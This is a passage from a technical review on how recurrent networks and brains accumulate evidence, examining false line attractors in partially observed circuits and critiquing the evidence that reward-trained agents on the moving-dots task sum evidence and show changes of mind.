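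*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) studied how a trained network handles modifiers, using an artificial vocabulary in which "extremely" strengthened the next word and "not" reversed the meaning of the next four. The network had a line attractor, with one eigenvalue very close to 1. Other modes, which decayed quickly, held the effects of the two modifiers for as long as the task required. The network therefore accumulated evidence, but the modifiers changed what each word contributed.

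*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes a general pattern from earlier text-classification work, in which N categories need a store with N − 1 dimensions. A line is enough for two categories, and a triangle for three. None of these networks has to decide when to stop reading, so the results are evidence for summing but not for a bound.

### False attractors in partial recordings

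Neuroscientists would like to run the same analysis on the brain, but they don't have its equations. Many therefore train an artificial network to reproduce recorded activity, then look for fixed points in that network. This works only if the artificial network has the same mechanism as the brain, not just the same output.

To check, researchers can replace the brain with a simulated circuit whose mechanism they already know. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) did this in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, using two circuits that both integrate a signal, a line attractor and a feedforward chain. In the chain, each pattern of activity triggers the next and none sustains itself.

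A chain of units can hold a running total even though all its eigenvalues are 0. Suppose 100 units stand in a row, each copies its neighbour's value at every step, and new evidence enters at one end. The sum of all the units is then the exact total of the last 100 pieces of evidence, because each piece keeps its full weight for 100 steps and then drops off the end. By the formula for a single eigenvector, this network should forget everything at once. But that formula applies only to patterns that keep their shape, and the activity in the chain moves from unit to unit without shrinking. A researcher who looked only for eigenvalues near 1 would therefore miss this integrator, even if they could see all 100 units.

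Qian and colleagues recorded 5% of the neurons in each of two simulated circuits, a line attractor and a chain. They fitted a linear model with five hidden dimensions to each set of recordings, supplying it with the true input. The model reproduced the recorded activity of both circuits very well, and both times it had the signature of a line attractor. Its slowest time constant was more than 64 times the next slowest, and other researchers had counted a ratio above 2 as sufficient. Only the first circuit actually had a line attractor, so the result for the chain was an artefact.

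In the chain, a neuron stays active for a long time because many other neurons keep sending it input. If most of those neurons are missing from the recording, a small model can reproduce the lingering activity only if its own units sustain it. Qian and colleagues proved a version of this for circuits driven by noise. As the chain grows and the number of recorded neurons stays the same, the model's largest eigenvalue approaches 1, though the true value remains 0.

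Symmetric circuits, where each connection is equally strong in both directions, did not cause the same error. The model never overestimated their longest memory, and it recovered a nearly perfect line attractor even from a small sample of neurons. But a researcher with a real recording doesn't know whether the circuit is symmetric. One would expect to find a line attractor in the fitted model whether the circuit is a true line attractor or a long chain.

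Four common fitting methods all produced false structure when applied to nonlinear circuits, including oscillations that the original circuit could not sustain. Adding units to the model to stand in for unrecorded neurons did not remove the effect. Researchers often give the model the fewest dimensions that explain most of the activity, which makes the problem worse by favouring self-sustaining patterns over long chains.

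Observing more neurons doesn't necessarily improve the estimate steadily. In *Benchmarking Geometric Assumptions in Active Learning for Non-Normal Neural Dynamics* (2026), fits to simulated circuits underestimated how chain-like the dynamics were when few neurons were visible, overestimated it at intermediate numbers, and were accurate only when almost the whole circuit was visible.

These results also affect how much weight to give dynamics fitted to animal recordings. Luo and colleagues gave their model the exact click times, which removes one source of error, but the linear model in the chain example also had the exact input. The slow direction they found in rats could belong to the recorded neurons or to a larger circuit that includes many unrecorded neurons. Their finding that clicks lose their influence at commitment is better supported, because it also rests on the rats' choices.

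### Recurrence or input?

A recorded area can also ramp without storing anything if an unrecorded area adds up the evidence and sends it the total. Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2025), in *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, warn that a model that has to infer its inputs can reproduce the activity perfectly while attributing to input what the circuit does itself. They also note that models with invented features sometimes reproduce activity better than models without them. They therefore test models on simulated networks that perform tasks, and score each model on how well it matches the activity, whether it invents features, and whether it recovers the true inputs.

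Studying residuals, the deviations of single trials from the average for the same condition, can reduce the problem. If the stimulus has the same effect on every trial, subtracting the average removes that effect. The remaining deviations show whether a chance disturbance grows, persists or dies away. In recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that reported perceptual decisions with saccades, the disturbances died away throughout the trial, at a changing rate. In an attractor network, by contrast, they should grow near the balanced state.

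Subtracting the average doesn't remove inputs that vary from trial to trial, and these can make a circuit's memory seem longer than it is. Suppose the recorded activity retains a fraction λ of itself at each step, while its input is noise that retains a fraction μ. An analyst who predicts each value of the activity from the previous one will estimate

apparent eigenvalue = (λ + μ) / (1 + λμ)

If λ is 0.5 and μ is 0.9, the apparent eigenvalue is 0.97. The circuit loses half of a disturbance in one step, but the analyst would conclude that this takes 20 steps. If λ is 0, the circuit has no memory, and the estimate is 0.9, which comes entirely from the input. In this simple case the error always makes decay look slower, so evidence that disturbances die away is more trustworthy than an estimate of how long they last.

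Knowing which neurons are connected can help a model recover the pattern of connection strengths in a circuit. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) models a simulated zebrafish circuit in which the activity of one group of cells depends on input from another. Without constraints, the model made little use of that input and relied on false recurrent connections within the group. Given a map of which connections between the groups existed, but not their strengths, it recovered the correct pattern.

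### Newer methods on a simulated decision circuit

Researchers have used Wong and Wang's circuit as a test case since at least 2016, when *Interpretable Nonlinear Dynamic Modeling of Neural Trajectories* learned the dynamics of the two-variable version from 90 simulated trajectories. Recovering the dynamics from the spikes of the full network is a harder test.

Rosinski, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Latent Neural Dynamics with Recognition-Parametrised Gaussian Process Dynamical Systems*, simulated the spiking circuit with 240 cells that favoured left, 240 that favoured right and 1,120 other excitatory cells. The stimulus lasted one second, at 11 levels of signed coherence. Their method fits the fixed points and their Jacobians as part of the model, which removes the need to search for them afterwards, and it makes no assumption about how irregularly the neurons spike. They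 did not give the method the cells' group labels.

The method recovered two stable points, one for each choice, separated by a boundary that ran through a saddle. Strong motion quickly moved the state to one side, while weak motion left it near the boundary until fluctuations pushed it to one side. The fitted dynamics could also predict the choice from the start of a trial, even at 0% coherence.

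The method succeeded here, but under favourable conditions. It received spikes from every excitatory cell in the circuit, which avoided the shortage of neurons that caused errors in the models of the chain. Rosinski and colleagues also chose two dimensions because they knew that two were enough. The method assumes that no outside input drives the circuit, although the moving dots did. When they applied it to 59 neurons and 163 trials from the frontal cortex of a mouse, it again found two stable states, but repeated fits also placed a fixed point where there probably isn't one.

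Even if the method recovers two attractors from a circuit that has two, it might also report two in a circuit that accumulates evidence in some other way. The method did recover a simulated oscillator with a single unstable point, so it doesn't always produce two attractors, but a long feedforward chain would be a more demanding test for false positives.

Qian and colleagues recommend disturbing the activity directly. In simulations of two-attractor, single-attractor and line-attractor systems, *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) found that more interventions improved the fitted dynamics, and that interventions of varied size at irregular times helped more than uniform ones. How well a model predicted later activity was a better guide to its accuracy than how well it reproduced activity it had already received.

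### When every unit is open

A researcher who studies an artificial network can skip the fitted model because every neuron is observed, the weights and inputs are known, and the Jacobian can be computed exactly. The false line attractor in the chain example therefore can't arise in the same way, but several other kinds of error are still possible.

A later layer can show a ramp without integrating anything, if an earlier layer has already added up the evidence from the dots and the later layer only passes the total along. One test is to let the total build up, then set the input from the earlier layer to zero. If the later layer holds the total itself, its decoded DV should stay where it was. This is a better test than freezing the input, because a layer that only passes along a frozen total would also have a constant DV.

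Elapsed time can also produce a ramp, and fixed-point analysis can make a timer look like a store. Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, studied slow points that networks form when they learn working-memory tasks. Near such a point, called a ghost, the dynamics reduce to

dκ/dt = r + κ²

where κ is the position along the slow direction and r is a small positive number. Starting from κ = 0, the state escapes after a time of about π / (2√r). If r is 0.0001, this takes 157 time units, and the network can use the delay to change its output at the right moment. At κ = 0 the eigenvalue along the slow direction is exactly 0, which in continuous time is also the signature of a perfect store. But a state at the ghost doesn't stay where it is put. Pushing κ from 0 to 0.01 would cut the remaining delay from 157 to 79 units, whereas on a line attractor the same push would simply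 remain.

A timer of this kind can mimic evidence accumulation when combined with a single stored sample. A network could use extrema detection, store the direction of the one strong frame and multiply it by a signal that grows with time. Its decoded DV would then ramp on single trials as well as on average. The network would have fixed points, a slow direction and a causal link to the choice, but it would never add two samples.

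An LSTM's forget gate depends on its current input, so the network might keep all its accumulated evidence when the screen is blank but lose 10% per step when dots are moving. An analysis with zero input would then give an eigenvalue of 1, even though the network leaks badly during the task. Researchers should repeat the search with typical inputs switched on, as Marraffa and colleagues did.

Comparing two matched trials avoids many of these difficulties. The researcher runs one trial normally, repeats it with the same noise but one weak motion pulse added to the input, and subtracts the first decoded DV from the second. The difference shows what the network does with the extra evidence, without relying on a fixed point or a linear approximation.

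| Mechanism | Eigenvalues per step | Difference in the DV after the pulse |
|---|---|---|
| Line attractor | One close to 1 | Stays the same size |
| Leaky integrator | Largest clearly below 1 | Shrinks by a fixed proportion each step |
| Feedforward chain | All 0 | Lasts for the length of the chain, then vanishes |
| Competing attractors | One above 1 at the saddle | Grows at first, then vanishes or reverses the choice |
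| One stored sample and a timer | Close to 1 in places | None, unless the pulse triggers or prevents storage |
| Ramp supplied by the input | Possibly all near 0 | Ends soon after the pulse |

The test works best with pulses of several sizes at several times, and with some trials that contain two pulses. If the network is an integrator, the effects of the two pulses should add. The decoder also has to read the part of the state that the network uses, so the researcher should check that the pulses shift the choice by the amount the DV implies. Even then, the result applies only to the network tested, because training the same design again can give a different solution. Genkin and colleagues also showed, by constructing examples, that networks with the same dynamics can have very different-looking activity.

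A bound is harder to find with these tools than a running total. In a network that chooses when to respond, the threshold may exist only in the output, where the probability of answering rises sharply once the total is large enough. The hidden state would then keep accumulating evidence if the trial didn't end. To check, a researcher can block the response, keep the dots moving and add a pulse after the network would have answered. The pulse should no longer move the DV if the hidden dynamics contain an absorbing bound, but it should move the DV as much as an earlier pulse would if the bound is only in the output.

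## An agent trained by reward to judge moving dots

Wispinski and colleagues trained a network on the response-time version of the dots task, giving it only raw video and rewards. They concluded that a primate-like way of deciding emerged as the network learned to earn rewards from noisy information. But they also trained a similar network with no memory, which could not accumulate evidence, and it behaved in much the same way. The main network's choices and response times therefore can't show whether it accumulates evidence, so the case for accumulation depends on the activity of its units.

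### From pixels to a response

The agent receives 60 video frames per second. Each frame is 55 pixels wide and 55 high, and contains seven dots. As in many monkey experiments, three sets of dots take turns on the screen, so a dot that moves coherently reappears three frames later, three pixels to one side. At every step, the agent gets the latest four frames, which is just enough to include a dot and its displaced copy. Each new frame therefore adds one new sample of motion. (In half of the training trials, the dots instead moved one pixel on every frame, but all the tests used the three-set version.)

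Many of these samples contain no signal. At 3.2% coherence, the probability that at least one of the seven dots moves coherently is 1 − 0.968⁷, or about 20%. At 25.6% coherence, it is 87%.

The first layer of the network has 64 filters. Each is a block of weights covering five by five pixels in all four frames, and the network applies it at every position in the image, an operation called convolution. A filter can learn to respond wherever the oldest frame has a dot and the newest frame has one three pixels to the right. The network sets negative responses to zero, then adds up each filter's responses over the whole image, which leaves 64 numbers. If the network kept the negative responses, these totals would depend on how many bright pixels the frames contain and hardly at all on which way the dots moved.

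The 64 numbers go to a layer of 128 LSTM units, which also receives the agent's previous action, its previous reward and a signal showing whether the task is on. Only this layer can retain evidence from before the latest four frames. Its output passes through an ordinary layer of 128 units to the critic and the actor, which chooses between "left", "right" and "wait". Wispinski and colleagues treat the filters as a rough counterpart of MT and the LSTM layer as a rough counterpart of LIP.

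While the dots are moving, the agent receives a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. It receives −0.1 for responding before the dots appear or after they have gone. The paper's methods text gives this last value as +0.1, which would reward false starts, but the task caption gives −0.1. At 0% coherence, the agent gets the reward half the time. If it never responds, the trial ends after three seconds.

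During training, the agent picks its actions at random according to the actor's probabilities, so it tries alternatives. For the tests, Wispinski and colleagues froze the weights and had the agent take the most probable action at every step. The trained agent therefore responds as soon as "left" or "right" becomes more probable than "wait".

### Patience and accuracy

The trained agents responded faster and more accurately when the motion was stronger. An S-shaped curve accounted for 99.6% of the variation in their choices across coherences, and they failed to respond on only 0.35% of trials.

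Apart from the three-second limit, the pressure to respond comes from the discount rate γ, not from a direct penalty for time in the rewards. During training, γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of delayed rewards, so that waiting k steps multiplies a reward's value by γᵏ. Waiting one more step therefore increases the expected discounted reward only if it multiplies the probability of being correct by more than 1/γ.

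| Discount rate γ | Value of a reward after 10 steps (167 ms) | Relative gain in accuracy that justifies one more step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.66 | 4.2% |
| 0.98 | 0.82 | 2.0% |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.0% |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | Any gain |

Wispinski's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Adaptive decision making in dynamic environments by artificial and biological agents*, contains an earlier version of the study and lists these four rates for the experiment. With 15 agents at each rate, higher values of γ made the agents slower and more accurate. In the fitted regression, raising γ by 0.01 lengthened the mean response time by about 113 milliseconds. Raising γ did not bias the agents towards either side.

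This resembles the effect of raising the bound in the drift-diffusion model, but the agents being compared were trained differently. A person can switch from careful to hasty when an experimenter asks, which none of these agents had to do.

Quax and van Gerven (2018), in *Emergent mechanisms of evidence integration in recurrent neural networks*, had produced a similar trade-off by penalizing time directly. Their agent saw a noisy image of a handwritten digit and could either name the digit or look again, with fresh noise. With a penalty of 0.005 or 0.01 for each extra look, the agent answered sooner but was slightly less accurate on the noisiest images.

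Wispinski and colleagues also trained agents that updated 180 times per second, three times per frame, to get a finer view of their internal activity. They list the same discount factor, γ = 0.99, for both versions. Each frame of delay therefore multiplied a reward by about 0.97 for the faster agents, compared with 0.99 for the 60 Hz agents, which gave the faster agents a stronger incentive to decide quickly. They found no qualitative differences between the versions, but the main accuracy figure comes from the 60 Hz agents and the counts of selective units come from the 180 Hz agents.

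### Beating a one-sample benchmark

Wispinski and colleagues built an accumulator by hand to estimate how much evidence the agents used. It had one filter for leftward motion and one for rightward motion, both designed with full knowledge of how the dots move. It took the difference between the two filters' totals, summed this over a fixed number of steps and chose left or right.

| Decider | Accuracy |
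|---|---|
| Hand-built, one sample | 80.3% |
| Hand-built, sum of two samples | 86.2% |
| Hand-built, sum of three samples | 89.1% |
| Trained 60 Hz agents, average of ten | 93.3% |

The agents exceeded the one-sample score after roughly a million training steps. Wispinski and colleagues infer that the agents were combining several samples from then on.

The discount rate also strongly affects how many samples are worth taking. In the benchmark, a second sample improves accuracy by 7.3% in relative terms, and a third by 3.4%. A decider that had to use the same number of samples on every trial should therefore stop after two if γ is 0.96, but take at least three if γ is 0.98 or above. The trained agents can do better than any decider of this kind because they can wait longer on just the trials that need it.

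That flexibility is also the problem with the benchmark, because an agent can beat 80.3% without accumulating evidence, by waiting for one extreme sample. With dots this sparse, the strategy should work well. At 3.2% coherence, a sample with at least one coherently moving dot appears about every five frames, or 80 milliseconds. With only seven dots in each frame, unrelated dots should seldom form a matching pair by chance, so an agent that waited for one would usually choose the correct side.

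### The same task without memory

Wispinski and colleagues tested this possibility by replacing the LSTM layer with an ordinary layer of 128 units. This layer responds only to its current input, so the agent can't remember any motion from before the latest four frames. The agent still receives its previous action and reward, but until it responds these are always "wait" and zero, so it can't use them to keep a running total.

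The nine memoryless agents easily beat the one-sample benchmark. They learned the task faster than the recurrent agents, and their accuracy and response times depended on coherence in a similar way. But unlike in the recurrent agents, decision-related activity in an example unit from a memoryless agent appeared only on the last step before the response. Wispinski and colleagues concluded that the memoryless agents were using extrema detection.

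The design of the memoryless agents rules out any long summation, so we can be unusually sure of their mechanism, whereas in a monkey extrema detection is a hypothesis that an experimenter has to argue against. The agents also show that ordinary training can produce an extrema detector without anybody programming the strategy.

The result also complicates the paper's broader argument that accumulation emerges in agents with recurrent connections because it helps them maximise reward in a noisy world. Recurrence is necessary almost by definition, because a running total needs a memory. But the experiment shows that an agent can do well at this task without a running total, and can learn to do so sooner. A recurrent agent could have learned the memoryless strategy too. Wispinski and colleagues tested the memoryless agents' accuracy against the benchmark but not against the recurrent agents'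 accuracy, so it is hard to say how much extra reward an agent gains by summing the evidence.

Other reward-trained agents have also produced similar behaviour through different mechanisms. *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* reports that recurrent and feedforward agents both learned to reproduce time intervals, but in distinct ways.

Confidence doesn't help much to identify the mechanism either. In another version of the task, the agent moved the shoulder and elbow of a simulated arm to touch one of two targets. Wispinski and colleagues compared these agents with 13 people who reached for targets on a screen and then rated their confidence. Just before the arm touched a target, the critic's estimate of the coming reward varied with coherence much as the people's ratings did. But any accurate critic should show this pattern, including one attached to an extrema detector,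 because the critic is trained to predict reward and correct choices are more common when the motion is strong.

### Do the units build up evidence?

Wispinski and colleagues tested whether the activity of each unit in the ten 180 Hz agents depended on coherence, using a separate regression for each direction of motion. They counted a unit as selective if either regression was significant.

| Layer | Both directions | One direction only | Neither | Selective in total |
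|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 convolutional filters | 63.3% | 11.7% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| 128 LSTM units | 66.0% | 6.9% | 27.1% | 72.9% |

With two tests per unit at the usual 5% level, about 10% of units would pass by chance, and both totals are well above that. The filter result supports the claim that the filters signal momentary evidence. Wispinski and colleagues read the LSTM result as a sign of accumulation, because they had measured how quickly each unit's activity built up.

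However, they measured the build-up as the change in activity between the start of the motion and the first full step of motion. That interval contains only one sample, so the measure can't distinguish a unit that adds each sample to its previous activity from one that copies the latest sample. If the average sample is 0.5, both units are at 0.5 after one step, and both show the same relationship with coherence. After ten steps, the adder is at 5 and the copier is still at 0.5. The 72.9% is therefore the share of LSTM units that respond to motion, and an unknown proportion of those units may accumulate it.

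The slope over later steps, once the filters' activity has levelled off, would be more informative. Running the original measure on the memoryless agents would also help, because if a large share of their units pass, the measure doesn't detect accumulation.

The plots of individual units are better evidence than the count. In the example from a recurrent agent, the average activity of a filter stays level while the dots move, but the average activity of an LSTM unit keeps changing, faster when the motion is stronger. When Wispinski and colleagues aligned the trials to the response, the LSTM unit approached its final level gradually. An extrema detector that responds at once should show its decisive change on the last step, as the memoryless agent did, and averaging trials aligned to the response would not spread that change over earlier steps. A recurrent agent could store one striking sample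 and respond later, but because later rewards are discounted, it would gain little by waiting.

The recurrent agents probably combine samples on difficult trials. The evidence is the activity of a few example units, averaged over correct trials, which isn't enough to tell whether early samples keep their full weight or leak away. On the easiest trials, the agents may not combine samples at all. Wispinski notes that at 100% coherence their decisions, too, were based on a single step of motion. But an accumulator would do the same if one very strong sample were enough to reach the bound.

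### Does the bound really fall?

Some LSTM units seemed to reach or exceed a particular level of activity just before the response. Wispinski and colleagues say the pattern best fits a bound that collapses over time, so that slower decisions end at a lower level.

A fixed bound could produce the same appearance, because the agent receives its evidence in a few large steps. If the bound is 1 and strong motion adds 0.7 per sample, the total passes the bound on the second sample, at 1.4. If weak motion adds 0.15 per sample, the total passes it on the seventh, at 1.05. The slower decision ends at a lower level even though the bound is the same. Comparing fast and slow decisions at the same coherence would reduce this problem, since the samples would be of similar size. The published description of the bound relies on the shape of the averaged activity, without a fitted model.

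Quax and van Gerven had seen a similar pattern in their digit-reading agent and offered another explanation. Their agent chose each action at random according to its probabilities, so even a small probability of answering would sometimes produce an answer if it lasted many steps. Long trials would then tend to end with weaker evidence. This can't explain the result in the dots agents, because Wispinski and colleagues had them take the most probable action during the tests.

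### Training without noise

Another nine agents had the usual LSTM layer but trained only on dots with 100% coherence. When Wispinski and colleagues tested them on the full range of coherences, their average accuracy did not differ significantly from the one-sample benchmark of 80.3%. With perfect motion, the first sample is enough to determine the answer and discounting favors an immediate response, so these agents gained nothing in training from remembering evidence. Wispinski and colleagues take this as a sign that accumulation emerges reliably only in noisy environments.

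The conclusion is plausible, but the test was also the first time the agents had seen weak motion, which could have lowered their scores whatever their strategy. According to Wispinski's thesis, two of the nine agents did develop activity that looked like accumulation, though less clearly than in the agents trained with noise. Wispinski suggests that the filters are unreliable early in training, so even clean dots reach the LSTM layer as a noisy signal. If so, noise inside the network can sometimes lead an agent to accumulate evidence even without noise in the dots.

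Experiments by Quax and van Gerven help clarify which kind of noise matters. They trained recurrent networks with supervised learning to classify noisy digits after a set number of steps. Extra steps improved accuracy when the noise changed at every step, but not when the same noisy image stayed on for the whole trial. Adding up samples is useful only if their errors differ, so an agent would have no more reason to accumulate evidence from a frozen noisy image than from a clean one.

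### A gradual ramp with no memory behind it

The memoryless dots agents could at least be told apart by their abrupt activity. Subaharan (2026), in *Dynamical Priors as a Training Objective in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a memoryless agent whose probability of acting rises gradually, as an accumulator's would. At each of 100 steps, the agent receives one number, s, between 0 and 1, and a small network without recurrence turns it into a probability of acting, p. Besides the usual rewards, training includes a penalty equal to the squared difference between p and a target, z. Leaving out a term that gives the target some momentum, z follows

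z(t) = α s(t) + (1 − α) z(t−1)

Here α is 0.15 when the signal is at or above the target and 0.4 when it is below, so z rises more slowly than it falls. The variable z is a leaky average of the signal, although Subaharan describes it as accumulating evidence. When α is 0.15, the influence of a past value halves in a little over four steps.

The agent can't reproduce this target, because it doesn't remember the previous value of z. The penalty is smallest when p equals the average of z over all the occasions on which the signal had its current value:

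p(s) = E[z | s]

For example, suppose the signal is now 0.6, and the target is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, depending on what came before. The agent can best reduce the penalty by outputting 0.5 in both cases. The history that makes z a summary of past evidence is then lost, so any gradual rise in p must come from a gradual rise in the signal.

In one of the three tasks, the signal climbs steadily and the agent earns a reward only if it acts within a certain time window. Any p that increases with s will ramp in that task. In another, the signal is noisy at first and then drifts upwards, and the penalty reduced the number of times p crossed 0.5 from 5.35 to 1.63 per run. In the third, the signal hovers around a threshold before crossing it. An agent trained only on rewards kept p nearly constant in the hovering and window tasks, whereas the agent trained with the penalty changed p over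 time. Subaharan calls this change "active evidence accumulation".

The measurements don't support that description. Subaharan recorded 40 runs per agent in each task and measured how abruptly p changed, how often it crossed 0.5 and when it first exceeded 0.6. These measures describe how p changes over time, but they don't show whether earlier signals affected it. Plotting p against the current signal would show this, because a memoryless agent's points would all fall on a single curve, while an accumulator would give different values of p for the same signal, depending on the earlier ones.

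The experiment does support Subaharan's narrower claim that the training objective can shape how an agent's action probabilities change over time without any change to its architecture. A smooth ramp may therefore reflect a smooth input, or a training target designed to look like accumulation, rather than an accumulator.

### Stimulating single units

The 2026 paper on the dots agents reports no experiment that alters their internal activity, but Wispinski's thesis does. The experiment was modelled on the stimulation of MT and LIP in monkeys. In one 180 Hz agent, Wispinski took units that favoured leftward or rightward motion and, one at a time, raised or lowered their activity throughout the dot motion. Stimulating a unit made the agent choose that unit's preferred direction more often and faster, both in the filters and in the LSTM layer.

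The two layers also seemed to differ in the way that MT and LIP do. Stimulating a filter had an effect like changing the coherence of the dots, while stimulating an LSTM unit had an effect like starting the accumulation a fixed amount closer to one bound. Wispinski fitted a drift-diffusion model to the results but describes the match with the monkey data as qualitative.

This is evidence that the stimulated units affect the choice, at least in that agent. Whether they hold the total is less clear, because continuous stimulation had a fixed effect instead of a growing one. The same puzzle arose when Hanks and colleagues stimulated LIP. In an LSTM, the stimulation may have changed the unit's output without changing its cell state, where the memory is. The total may also be spread over many units, so that any one of them contributes little.

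### Tests that nobody has run on this agent

| Claim | Tests on the dots agents | Tests still missing |
|---|---|---|
| The state sums evidence | One-sample benchmark, activity of single units, comparison with memoryless agents | Motion pulses at different times, fixed-point analysis |
| A bound ends deliberation | Activity aligned to the response | Motion pulses after a blocked response |
| The state causes the choice | Stimulation of single units in one agent, in the thesis only | Changes to the hidden state along the decoded DV |

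Motion pulses would be the most direct way to find out how long the agent retains a sample. In this task, a pulse could be as small as one coherently moving dot added to an otherwise identical video.

A fixed-point analysis could then show how the agent retains the evidence, but it would have to cover all 256 numbers in the LSTM layer's state, because each of the 128 units has a cell state as well as an output.

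Some of the tests from animal research are also easier to run on the agent. When the agent is tested, the only randomness comes from the dots, so a researcher could measure directly whether the variance of the decoded DV grows linearly, without estimating and subtracting spiking noise. Wispinski and colleagues set aside measures such as spike-count variance because they considered them too close to biological detail, but this test doesn't depend on spikes.

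Fitting extrema detection and integration models to choices and response times would also distinguish the two more decisively in the agent than in people, whose sensitivity and non-decision time are hard to estimate. The agent has no sensory or motor delays, so its non-decision time is known, and a researcher can read the momentary evidence directly from the filters.

Testing for a bound by blocking the agent's response would also be simple. The agent receives its previous action as an input, but that action is normally "wait" until the agent responds, so a forced delay would not by itself give the LSTM layer an unfamiliar input.

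## Changes of mind read from artificial networks

Wispinski and colleagues also report that their agents change their minds. They found that the agents' reversals, like those decoded in monkeys, were more frequent when the motion was weak and corrected more errors than they introduced. However, neither pattern requires an agent to accumulate evidence, and corrections should outnumber new errors whenever an agent's final answers are more accurate than an early reading of its activity.

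### A decoder trained on the last step

The agents that answer with a simulated saccade can't reverse a choice in their behaviour, because their first response is final. Wispinski and colleagues therefore looked for reversals in the LSTM layer of one representative 180 Hz agent. They trained a logistic regression to predict the agent's choice from the layer's activity at the response step, then applied the same weights to every other step.

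Because the decoder uses one set of weights throughout, a change in the decoded DV can't come from a change of decoder. But the decoder was trained only on activity at the moment of response, so it has to extrapolate to steps on which the agent was still waiting. When the dots appeared, before the agent had seen any motion, the average DV was already 2.2, or odds of nine to one for "right". Yet the agent chose its preferred side only 50.9% of the time. Wispinski and colleagues corrected for this offset by using 2.2 as the dividing line instead of zero.

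They counted a reversal if the DV had been at least 10 units past that line, on the side opposite the final choice, for at least four consecutive steps. This means a DV above 12.2 before a final leftward choice, or below −7.8 before a rightward one. They report that most other settings of these criteria gave similar results.

Four steps last about 22 milliseconds, whereas DePasquale and colleagues required at least 50 milliseconds on each side of the line for rats. A shorter minimum may be reasonable for an agent with no neural delays, but its screen changes only once every three steps, so a reversal could reflect as few as two samples of motion.

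The margin of 10 is hard to interpret because, away from the response, the DV greatly overstates how settled the choice is. If the DV were true log odds, a value of 12.2 would mean odds of about 200,000 to one for a rightward choice, and −7.8 would mean about 2,400 to one for a leftward choice. Wispinski and colleagues evaluated each agent on up to 7,000 trials. Even if the DV had fallen below −7.8 on every trial, only about three should have ended in a rightward choice. But the chi-squared value they report for reversals, 43.28, is possible only if there were at least 44 reversals.

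The training method may explain this. During evaluation, the agent takes its most probable action, which depends entirely on the layer's output at that step. If a flat boundary perfectly separates the activity for left and right responses, scaling up all the weights always improves the regression's fit, so the size of the DV depends on when the fitting stops or how heavily it penalises large weights. Peixoto and colleagues checked their DV in monkeys by stopping the dots and seeing what the animal chose, but the agent's DV has not been checked in this way.

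With these criteria, reversals became less common as coherence rose (p = 0.001), and corrective changes outnumbered erroneous ones (chi-squared = 43.28, p < 0.0001). The chi-squared test treats trials as the independent cases, so its p-value applies only to this one agent. Wispinski and colleagues say the decoding results extend to all the models they analysed.

### Reversals in the path of an arm

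The agents with a simulated arm can visibly reverse a choice by setting off towards one target and then touching the other. Wispinski and colleagues compared ten of these agents with the 13 people who had reached for targets on a screen.

| | 13 people | 10 arm agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer reversals as coherence rises | p = 0.0015 | p = 0.024 |
| More corrective than erroneous changes | p = 0.00003, one-tailed | p = 0.048, one-tailed |

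The evidence for corrective changes is much weaker in the agents. A one-tailed test checks for a difference in only one direction, which is defensible here because the monkey and human results gave reason to expect that direction. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.096, so the result's statistical significance depends on using the one-tailed test.

Resulaj and colleagues had removed the dots as soon as the hand moved, but here the dots stayed on until the person touched a target, so both people and agents could collect new evidence throughout the reach. The agents also had an incentive to start early because, to speed up learning, Wispinski and colleagues gave them a small reward on each step for how far forward the fingertip was, up to 0.0015 at the screen. An agent could earn this reward before it had evidence about which target was correct, so an early lean to one side may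 not reflect a provisional decision.

Memory is also hard to infer from an arm's movements because the arm itself can store evidence. Suppose a network with no recurrent connections pushes the arm right or left in proportion to the latest sample of motion. Each push changes the arm's velocity, so without friction the velocity is a running total of all the pushes. The network receives the arm's velocity and position as inputs, and could use them to decide where to go without storing anything in its own units. Wispinski and colleagues report that the arm agents' internal activity resembled that of the saccade agents, so the arm agents may not have relied on this. But an arm agent without memory would still not be a clean control, because it could accumulate evidence through the arm.

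### Why corrections outnumber errors

The following argument is not in the paper. Suppose a researcher reads an agent's preference twice on each trial, once early and once at the end. Call the share of trials with two correct readings A, the share with a corrective change C, and the share with an erroneous change E. Then

early accuracy = A + E

final accuracy = A + C

and subtracting one from the other gives

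C − E = final accuracy − early accuracy

If accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, corrective changes must exceed erroneous ones by 20 percentage points, whatever mechanism produced the two readings.

| Relation between the two readings | Corrective | Erroneous | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correct early reading ever changes | 20% | 0% | 20 points |
| The readings are independent | 27% | 7% | 20 points |
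| Every early error changes | 30% | 10% | 20 points |

The rule for the agent is more complicated because it accepts a large excursion at any time. But under any rule of this kind, the final choice on a reversal trial is the opposite of the earlier reading, so the change is corrective exactly when the final choice is correct. The chi-squared test therefore checks whether the agent was right on more than half of its reversal trials. The 60 Hz version of the agent was right on 93.3% of all trials, so a result above half is not surprising.

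Corrective changes of mind can outnumber erroneous ones even when the early reading contains no information. If a faulty decoder picks a side at random early in the trial and the agent's final choice is right 90% of the time, the two disagree on half the trials. Corrective changes appear on 45% of all trials and erroneous ones on 5%. About 68 such reversals would give a chi-squared value of 43.

Decoding errors could also explain why reversals are more common when the motion is weak, since those trials last longer. If the DV has a 0.1% chance per step of starting a false excursion, the chance of at least one is 3% in a 30-step trial and 11% in a 120-step trial.

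Changes of mind don't necessarily correct more errors than they introduce, however, because the trials on which they occur may be unusually difficult. In the experiment by Atiya and colleagues, people were less accurate on trials with a change of mind than on other trials, and their changes were reliably corrective only at 12.8% and 25.6% coherence. The agent's result therefore shows that its reversals were not mostly late errors that overturned correct decisions, but it doesn't show how the agent reached its final choice.

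### Apparent reversals without accumulation

An extrema detector has no tentative choice to revise before it responds, but a decoder that picks up the current sample would still show apparent changes of mind.

Take the detector from the earlier numerical example, which responds to the first sample above +2 or below −2. Samples have a standard deviation of 1 and a positive mean, so "right" is correct. Suppose the researcher counts a reversal whenever a discarded sample went past 1 in size on the side opposite to the final choice. For a correct response, that means a sample between −2 and −1 must arrive before the response. Its probability is

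P(corrective) = [m / (m + u + d)] × [u / (u + d)]

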